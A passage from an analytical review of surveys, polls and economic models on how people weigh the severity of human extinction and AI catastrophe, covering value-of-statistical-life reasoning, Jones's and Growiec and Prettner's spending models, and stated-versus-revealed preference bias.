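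The rise from 50% to 77% in Britain is therefore compatible with people's values staying the same, because someone who cares how good the future will be should mind losing it more when it is better. In an earlier study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues similarly found that respondents who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51), although the average respondent expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

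The rise from 23% to 50% is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to treat the answers as people's values, because the values they seem to show depend on a few sentences of text. A researcher who used only the version without the reminder would conclude that three-quarters of the British respondents thought losing all later generations was no worse than 4.8 billion deaths. With the reminder, the researcher would report an even split.

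Schubert and colleagues suspect that the unprompted answers partly reflect a failure to think about the long term. In support, they found that respondents who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, since no group received a similar reminder about the suffering of the first 80%. Each respondent saw just one version. Researchers could better test what people value by showing them both versions, along with arguments on each side, and asking which answer they stand by.

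The percentages also leave out people who ranked the outcomes in another order, such as anyone who would rather humanity died out than lived on in a ruined world. If we count them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures fall to 19% unprompted, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the good future. In a further study at the University of Oxford, 34 of the 99 students who read the unprompted version did not give the expected order, and 37% of the rest found extinction uniquely bad.

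People who prioritize preventing extinction gave very different answers. Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, mostly through a newsletter and social media groups. Of those who read the unprompted version and gave the expected order, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad. The sample is small, and people who already hold that view are more likely to take up the cause. But if such people write the definitions of catastrophe, they will probably give the distant future more weight than the public does unprompted.

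### Why a terrible outcome can rank sixth

Severity is only one reason to give a risk priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) also asked people how likely they thought extinction was, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority. They surveyed 185 Americans in July 2022 and 143 people in China in February 2023.

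| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction would be bad | 69% | 70% |
| Neither good nor bad | 25% | 21% |
| Good | 6% | 9% |
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance required for top priority | 30% | 40% |
| Respondents whose required chance exceeded their estimate | 71% | 64% |

The differences between the countries in the estimated and required chances were not statistically significant. The American question about the chance of extinction covered the next 100 years, while the Chinese one covered this century. The Americans' median estimate was close to the 6% that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk.

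The required chance is probably a poor measure of how severe respondents think the outcome is. Under expected value reasoning, which multiplies the chance of an outcome by how good or bad it is, a worse outcome needs a smaller chance to deserve the same attention. But a 30% chance of losing 8 billion people comes to 2.4 billion expected deaths, so respondents who reasoned this way would have to think that some other problem was about as bad as that. They were more likely doing something else, such as naming a chance that sounded high.

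Other answers from the American sample support this. When the question mentioned no other issue, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Yet 71% gave a required chance above their own estimate, which implies that it should not be the highest priority. Since the two figures add up to 134%, at least 34% of the sample must have contradicted themselves. The median respondent wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk, and thought it currently spent 2%.

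In March 2024, Coleman and colleagues asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues. Healthcare came first with a mean rank of 2.6, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Extinction came sixth at 5.3, ahead of transportation and car crashes, but people disagreed sharply about it. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with about 2.3 if people had ranked it at random, so a large share must have placed it near the top or near the bottom.

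Two experiments tested whether people would change their priorities if they reasoned differently. In the first, half of the 1,000 American respondents began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority, then answered the same question about extinction. The researchers adapted this technique from work on insensitivity to scope, hoping the contrast would highlight how much larger extinction is.

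Asking about a city first more than halved the median required chance for extinction, from 20% to 9.5%. If the required chance measured severity, this would mean that people judged extinction about twice as bad after thinking about a city. But the city question had no significant effect on priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour current issues such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

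The second experiment, with 568 Americans, gave half of them 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value reasoning. Of those trained, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The trained group was then told to use the method, but their priorities were almost identical to those of the untrained group (−0.69 against −0.68), and so was their required chance (20% against 22%). The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more of them held that extinction wasn't likely enough to come first. The researchers had expected the opposite.

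Among people who received neither treatment, average answers differed between the two experiments by more than either treatment changed them. These people leaned towards preventing extinction in the first experiment and towards current issues in the second, which took place two months later with Americans from the same recruitment website. The experiments asked different questions beforehand, which may explain the gap. So a priority that training does not easily change may still depend on the questions asked before it.

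Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their data allow other explanations for extinction's low rank. A respondent could judge extinction to be the worst possible outcome and still put healthcare first because governments know how to build hospitals and may not know how to prevent extinction. Two-thirds of the respondents in the training experiment agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk, but the researchers did not ask by how much. They also did not closely examine whether people feel they owe more to those who are alive and suffering now. So the low rank is weak evidence that people think extinction would be only moderately bad.

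These studies asked about extinction in general, with AI as one example alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. All the interviews took place before the warnings about AI that dominated the news in September 2026.

### Present harms, and what experts see differently

Some critics of AI companies have argued that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Respondents read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

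Respondents were nevertheless much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. We cannot infer from this which they would consider worse. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may worry more about a harm that is already happening, even if she thinks extinction would be a thousand times as bad.

AI experts and the public differ both in what they expect from AI and in how they weigh its risks. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner and colleagues compared 1,110 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. Both groups rated 71 possible developments, in areas from healthcare to warfare, for how likely, risky, useful and desirable they were. The experts considered the developments more likely, less risky and more useful. From these ratings, the researchers calculated that risk counted half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgement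 and a third as much in the experts'.

So if a development became one point riskier on the scale, the public would need half a point of extra benefit to make up for it, and experts would need a third of a point. If that difference extends to catastrophes, experts would accept risks that the public would refuse, even when both groups agreed on the size of the risks and benefits. But most of the 71 developments were far from catastrophic, and a point on a rating scale has no fixed value in lives or money.

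### What the 2026 polls measured

Pollsters asked Americans about AI catastrophe in September 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Ipsos surveyed 1,277 people for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September.

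The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, as Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. Its sample was 1,202, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC followed in October, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports its results.

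| Poll | Question, in brief | Answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Belief about likelihood |
| The Argument | Is extinction because of AI likely? | 27% yes | Belief about likelihood |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Likelihood and severity together |
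| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which concerns you more, people using AI to do harm or AI agents doing it themselves? | 52% people, 33% agents | Likelihood and severity together |
| Politico | Pause development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue | Policy preference |
| Reuters | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad | Policy preference |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require independent safety standards, even if they slow development? | 86% support | Policy preference |
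| Associated Press | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Policy preference |

None of these questions measures severity by itself. How bad people consider extinction is less obvious than pollsters may think. About three in ten of Coleman and colleagues' respondents did not call it bad, and those who do can still disagree enormously about how bad it is.

Questions about likelihood are the easiest to classify. On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The answer expresses a belief, whatever the respondent thinks of the outcome. Politico's categories are less clear. A 1% chance of rain is negligible, but many people would call a 1% chance of human extinction significant, so the word "significant"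 can reflect how bad the outcome is as well as how likely it seems. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 22% of Politico's respondents saw a very small risk or none, but the poll's categories can't be converted into percentages.

Questions about concern don't separate likelihood from severity, but changes in the answers over time suggest which matters more. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% three years later, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals probably came to think this outcome was more likely, or began to see AI as a political issue with President Trump on the other side. It is hard to believe they came to think the end of humanity would be worse.

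People can believe that AI may cause a catastrophe, or worry that it will, without making it a political priority. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. This doesn't show that these voters "don't care", as the title of Jain's report says. Voters who can name only two issues may pick ones on which their vote could make a difference, and the Associated Press poll found that few Americans thought either major party was better at handling AI.

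Answers about policy also depend heavily on the options offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% wanted a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop until somebody can evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. In the UK, an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* found that 37% favoured a pause and 18% favoured stopping altogether.

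Even if every poll got the same answer to a policy question, that answer would not show how severe people think the harms would be. One person might support a pause because they think AI has a 50% chance of causing a bad recession, and another because they think it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Noetel's Australian survey avoided part of this problem by stating the probabilities in its questions.

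### Harm without deaths

The most common questions about outcomes without deaths concern human control and work. In the Associated Press poll, about 8 in 10 Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. These answers show what people want the government to do, but not why they think losing control would be bad. Some may value self-government for its own sake, while others may expect a loss of control to end in mass death. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, brought up *The Terminator*, in which he said robots "came back and killed everybody".

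To separate these reasons, an interviewer would have to state that nobody dies, as in outcome L (the permanent end of elected government). The polls above don't, so they cannot show how many deaths people would consider as bad as L.

ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports on a King's College London survey in which half the public expects AI's impact on jobs to be worse than a normal recession, and 57% expect widespread unemployment. Respondents were predicting the size of the damage, but the same benchmark could measure how severe they consider an outcome. An interviewer could ask whether the permanent loss of elections would be worse than a normal recession, then whether it would be worse than the Great Depression, and so on. Respondents could then rank that loss among events they know something about.

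The sterility version of Parfit's comparison comes closest to showing how severe people think a catastrophe without deaths would be. If everybody became sterile, humanity would end without anyone being killed. Of the British respondents who gave the expected order, 47% found the step from 80% to 100% sterile the greater one. This result is somewhat relevant to a future in which AI systems peacefully replace humanity. But respondents only compared two steps, so their answers don't show whether they thought universal sterility was worse than, say, a billion deaths.

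Their judgement might also change if AI systems carried on after the last humans. Of the reasons Coleman and colleagues offered for why extinction would be bad, respondents most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. AI successors that preserved human knowledge could prevent some of the loss of progress, and a gradual replacement could avoid the pain, but people might still feel they had failed future generations. Researchers could vary these features in a choice experiment to see which matter.

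### Whose answers are missing

The severity judgements in these studies come from a narrow part of the affected population. All the respondents were adults who take online surveys. Schubert and colleagues surveyed people in the UK and the US, plus a small group of activists, and only 35% of their main British sample were women. Coleman and colleagues also recruited 202 people in China, but 59 failed an attention check, which left 143. The American and Chinese answers were similar, which is encouraging, but a fairly large difference could go undetected in samples this small.

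People in other countries may see AI very differently. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Respondents in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to society, while those in Nigeria were the most optimistic, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Many of those surveyed worried about AI taking control.

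These answers are about what people expect, and optimists may dread extinction as much as anyone. But the optimism in poorer countries often comes from hopes for economic growth and more opportunities, so people there could lose more than Americans from a long delay in AI development. A Nigerian who hopes AI will bring a clinic to her town may accept a higher risk of catastrophe than an American who already has one nearby, even if they agree on how bad the catastrophe would be. She may also reject the risk as firmly as the American does. To find out, researchers would have to ask her about the delay, the clinic and the catastrophe in the same question.

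## Inferring values from behaviour, and extending them to catastrophe

Inferring values from real choices avoids the wording problems of surveys. But nearly all the choices researchers can study involve small risks, so applying the results to a catastrophe requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

The engineer Chauncey Starr made an early attempt to infer values from behaviour in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). For activities such as skiing, flying and using electric power, Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and compared them with the benefit in dollars, measured as what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income. The risk people lived with rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be about eight times as dangerous. People also seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times as great from activities they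 chose, such as skiing, as from those they could hardly avoid, such as electric power.

Starr treated existing death rates as acceptable because he assumed society had found a reasonable balance by trial and error. But people may live with a risk because they don't know about it or can't escape it. And a technology that has not yet killed anyone has no death rate to study.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each should be. The ratings of current risk were barely related to the ratings of benefit, and the participants thought most of the risks were too high. If they were typical, Starr had measured the risk people put up with, which may be far more than they find acceptable.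 The participants would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities, so they did agree with Starr's pattern as an ideal. Their tolerance also depended on whether a risk was unfamiliar or dreaded, as an AI catastrophe probably would be.

### How wages put a price on risk

Economists kept the idea of inferring values from behaviour, but looked for choices in which people clearly give something up for safety. Dangerous jobs are the main example. Suppose two jobs are identical except that, each year, one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers and pays $1,000 more. If the extra $1,000 is just enough to persuade 10,000 workers to take the riskier job, they receive an extra $10 million between them each year, and on average one more of them dies. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists compare the pay and death rates of thousands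 of workers and use statistics to remove the effects of factors such as education and industry.

Purchases give the same kind of information. If someone pays $100 for a device that removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the rate is $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags as examples. They add that American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

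Nobody in these examples has agreed to die for $10 million. The figure is a rate, like a speed of 60 miles an hour, which a car can reach without driving for an hour. Economists derive it from expected utility. Suppose a person with wealth w has a probability p of dying this year. Her utility is U(w) if she lives and D(w) if she dies, which can be above zero because she cares about the people she leaves her money to. Her expected utility is

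(1 − p) × U(w) + p × D(w)

If p rises very slightly, the extra wealth per unit of risk that keeps her expected utility the same is

value of a statistical life = [U(w) − D(w)] ÷ [(1 − p) × U′(w) + p × D′(w)]

The numerator is what she loses by dying. The denominator is what one more dollar is worth to her, averaged over living and dying (U′ and D′ are the gains in utility from that dollar). The rate is higher for richer people because an extra dollar is worth less to them. Estimates from wages also depend on whether workers know how dangerous their jobs are.

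The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The department updates the figure for prices and incomes, and for 2024 it was $13.7 million. At that rate, preventing 50 deaths is worth $685 million, so the two thresholds in California's SB 53, 50 casualties and $1 billion, are fairly close. The Delphi study's top level implies a rate of $100,000 per death, which is 1/137 of the official one.

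### What to spend on AI's existential risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has applied this rate to existential risk from AI, which includes the risk that AI kills everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States cut back activity in response to a virus with a mortality risk of around 0.3%, and lost about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year). Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least as large as the mortality risk from the virus, so spending a similar share of GDP on prevention might be worthwhile.

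The comparison is weak evidence of what people want. Nobody chose the 4%, which resulted from government orders and private caution. Jones does not argue that it was the right amount, and it may have been too low. In 2020 Jones and two colleagues calculated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would kill 0.44% of people.

The value of a statistical life is a better starting point. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the American economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending might remove only part of it.

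The March 2025 draft, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, allows for this with a simple model. A person divides her income between consumption, c, and spending on prevention, x. AI then kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here V is the utility of the rest of her life, and β reduces it because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar she gives up costs her exactly as much utility as the extra chance of survival is worth. If s is the share of her income that goes to prevention, this condition becomes

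s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption, so $10 million ÷ $56,000 gives about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a low figure for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, and gets a lower bound:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

To find the best amount, Jones has to assume how far spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% and comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, leaving 0.75%. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. Varying one assumption at a time changes this amount as follows.

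| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value a future population as large as today's | 29.5% |

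Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These shares are much larger than a value of $10 million per life can justify. In the baseline case, a person who gives up 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years pays about $88,000, and her risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The mismatch arises because the calculation counts ten years of spending when working out how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. With all ten years of cost included, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, since even the first dollar buys only about 60 cents' worth of safety. The lower bound of 1.8% is likewise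 correct for a single year of spending, but spread over ten years it comes to 0.18% a year.

Higher estimates of the risk would justify large spending again. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5%, and the calculation keeps the other baseline assumptions and counts all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend is about 8% of income a year. (The median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction from all causes.) So the result depends mainly on the size of the risk and on how much safety the money would buy, which nobody has measured.

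The later versions keep the original conclusions. According to the abstract of the published chapter, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified under most of the assumptions considered. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones, puts this at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) describes a third of that, about $100 billion, as easy to justify. The corrected lower bound of 0.18% of GDP is about $56 billion.

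### Growth against the risk of extinction

That calculation assumes that companies will develop AI whatever happens. Earlier, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. Suppose that each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times a year's consumption of $40,000. Another year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and gains 10%, so it is worth having. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption, and they should stop using the AI when that value reaches ten times a year's consumption.

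How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ = 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same utility. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
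| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from another year is 12% and the gain is 10%, so people should stop immediately, regardless of how risk-averse they are.

The drop from 33% to 4% comes entirely from the shape of the utility function. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the formula is u = 7 − 1/c, so utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would then justify at most a 1-in-7 risk of extinction. Log utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk.

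Longer lives can justify larger risks than greater wealth can. According to August 2025 slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, people with γ = 3 would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates. In this model, dying of cancer is as bad for a person as dying together with everyone else.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find a much lower limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who acts for all humanity and could let AI take over the economy's decisions. If this raised growth to 30% a year, a planner with γ = 1.5 who discounted the future by 3% a year would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction.

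This limit is so low because Growiec and Prettner assume that life is already very good. They set the utility of death equal to that of living on a bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, and people are so close to the maximum possible utility that they have almost nothing to gain. Jones instead chose the utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, which matches estimates of the value of a statistical life. With that value, the same calculation gives a limit of about 16%.

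Growiec and Prettner also calculate that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. For this calculation they use log utility, which makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, much closer to Jones's figure. Consumption would be growing by 30% a year, so even people living on the remaining eighth would return to today's standard of living within about seven years.

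### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about spending, but they don't use a utility function. They take the method that American agencies use for road safety and apply it to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war over the next century. This gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in one within the next decade.

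They then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including AI safety research, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, and nuclear arms control. They judge that these measures would reduce the risk of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. An average American's chance of dying would fall by at least five-ninths of that, since the catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people. Across 330 million Americans, this would save about 181,500 lives on average.

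These lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

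The weakest number in the calculation is the reduction in risk. It rests on the claim that, in a large set of imagined worlds like ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. Under the calculation's cautious assumptions, the programme isn't worthwhile if the reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points, and no data can show whether it is. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. But the AI measures account for at most $10 billion of the total, so the calculation doesn't show how much to spend on AI.

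Some philosophers want governments to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley also argue that this could require severe sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. Cost-benefit analysis asks people to pay only about as much as their own safety is worth to them. But that is true only if people value protection from a shared catastrophe at the same rate as protection from an accident at work.

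### From small risks to large ones

The value of a statistical life is accurate only for small changes in risk. A hypothetical example shows how quickly the error grows for larger changes. Suppose a person expects to consume $2 million over the rest of her life and her value of a statistical life is $10 million. She has γ = 2 and leaves nothing to anyone. Her utility is U = 6 − 1/w if she lives, where w is her consumption in units of $2 million, and 0 if she dies.

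| Risk of death | Value at $10 million per life | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,000 | $106,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $667,000 | $2.5 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $1 million | No amount is enough |
| 100% | $10 million | $1.67 million | No amount is enough |

At a 1% risk, the simple multiplication that Jones uses is off by only about 5%, far less than the uncertainty about the risk itself. At 10%, it matters a great deal whether we measure what a person would pay to avoid the risk or what they would accept to bear it. Leaders of several AI companies have put the risk at 10% to 25%. If people have a right not to be put in danger, the correct measure is what they would accept, and for many of them no sum might be enough.

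The rate should also hold for risks much smaller than those in wage studies. The American judge Richard Posner valued each life at only $50,000 when assessing the tiny risk that a particle accelerator destroys the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) rejects this, arguing that a life doesn't lose value when the danger to it becomes less likely, and repeats the calculation with $5 million. The formula supports that view, because the rate approaches a fixed number as p approaches zero. In practice, people may pay almost nothing to avoid tiny risks, but that could be because they ignore them.

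### Broome's objection

In *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), the philosopher and economist John Broome argued that the method fails even for ordinary projects. Suppose a new road will kill one of a million people, and each of them would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of being the victim. The death then counts as a cost of $10 million. If the government knew who would die, that person might refuse any sum, because money is useless to the dead. The cost would then be unlimited, though the road and the number of deaths would be the same. Broome thought the road could not be a better project just because nobody knew who the victim would be.

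Economists including James Buchanan and Michael Jones-Lee replied in 1979 that people must make such decisions before they know the outcome. Everyone who might use the road, including the eventual victim, could reasonably prefer a world with roads and small risks to one without either. On this view, the government imposes a risk on each person, and the right price for that risk is the one the person puts on it.

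The reply is in one way stronger for extinction than for roads. The government knows that the road will kill someone, but nobody knows whether AI will kill anyone, so the calculation does not leave out a particular victim who would refuse. Everyone could agree in advance to the same 1% risk if they all received enough in return, but in practice some would not receive enough. A farmer who expects little from AI bears the same risk of extinction as the owner of an AI company, and so does a young child, who cannot agree to it.

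### When everyone dies together

When a roofer dies at work, their family, friends and country carry on. In the formula, D(w) includes the value the roofer places on that. Extinction would destroy them too, so D(w) falls and the loss U(w) − D(w) grows. How much it grows depends on how much people care about what happens after they die, which we can't infer from wages for dangerous work.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) work out the difference in a model where each person has a yearly chance m of dying individually and a chance M of dying in an extinction. A completely selfish person treats the two risks alike and multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m) × (1 − M), the chance that she is alive to enjoy it. For someone who cares equally about all her descendants, births can make up for individual deaths. If the family stays the same size, she multiplies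 by (1 − M) alone, because only extinction can end the family line. Values based on job risks would then understate how much she would give up to prevent extinction.

Jones can reply that the baseline deliberately leaves out future generations, so if anything it should be too low. Adding a future population as large as today's nearly doubles the best share of GDP in the model, from 15.8% to 29.5%. But Jones chose the size of that population and the value of its lives, because there is no observed behaviour to infer them from.

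Growiec and Prettner also find that people who expect extinction become more impatient, because they are less sure of having a future to save for. This makes investments that pay off slowly less attractive, including those in preventing extinction, unless people believe a particular measure will reduce the danger. Low spending on prevention is therefore poor evidence of how bad people think extinction would be, as is extinction's low rank in surveys.

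Cost-benefit analysis is also harder to defend when the risk is extinction. Economists often defend it by arguing that the people who gain from a project could compensate those who lose and still be better off, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Any compensation would have to come beforehand. At $100,000 each for a 1% risk, 340 million Americans would be owed $34 trillion, more than their economy produces in a year. A whole country can't collect extra pay for danger as one worker can, because the worker's pay buys things that everyone else keeps producing. The country could do so only if AI made it much richer, and most of that wealth would come after people had begun to bear the risk.

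A government could instead set a fixed limit on the probability of extinction. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers a limit far below 1 in 10^15 a year and accepts that this limit would look too strict under some forms of cost-benefit analysis. But it points out that a cost-benefit argument can show at most that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

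### Losing self-government

It is hard to infer from people's behaviour how they would trade self-government against money or risk of death. No employer pays extra for a job with a 1-in-10,000 chance of permanently ending elections. People do leave dictatorships for democracies, but they usually also gain income and physical safety, and their move doesn't determine whether either country holds elections.

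The economic models fill this gap with assumptions. In Jones's models, people care only about staying alive and how much they consume. Outcome L, in which AI permanently ends elected government and nobody dies, would not make them worse off if their incomes stayed the same. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, "doom" includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, and Growiec and Prettner give life after doom a value of zero. If L counts as disempowerment, it is as bad in their model as the death of everyone on Earth.

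Outcome D, with 10,000 deaths and intact institutions, costs $137 billion at the official American rate of $13.7 million per life. D is worse than L under Jones's assumptions, but L can be hundreds of thousands of times worse than D under Growiec and Prettner's.

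## Why stated and inferred values differ, and by how much

Surveys and behaviour can give trade-off rates that differ severalfold, because people may not have settled values, report them honestly or act on accurate beliefs. Surveys tend to give higher values than behaviour for ordinary goods but lower values for reducing small risks of death, so no single correction converts one into the other.

### How large the gap is

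Economists measure hypothetical bias by asking some participants what they would pay for a good and having others buy the same good with real money. They then divide the average hypothetical amount by the average real one. A ratio of 1 means no bias.

In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 studies of this kind and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about 3. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that used the same method to ask for hypothetical and real payments. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio was 1.35, so in half of the comparisons people overstated by 35% or less. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis, puts the overstatement at a factor of two, based on 462 comparisons from 87 studies. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn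 and Hu, 2018) used 131 studies to look for the sources of the bias and ways to reduce it.

Part of the disagreement may come from a few extreme results. Murphy and colleagues found that most ratios were modest but some were very large. If nine of ten comparisons have a ratio of 1.35 and the other has a ratio of 18, the same data give a median of 1.35 and an average of about 3.

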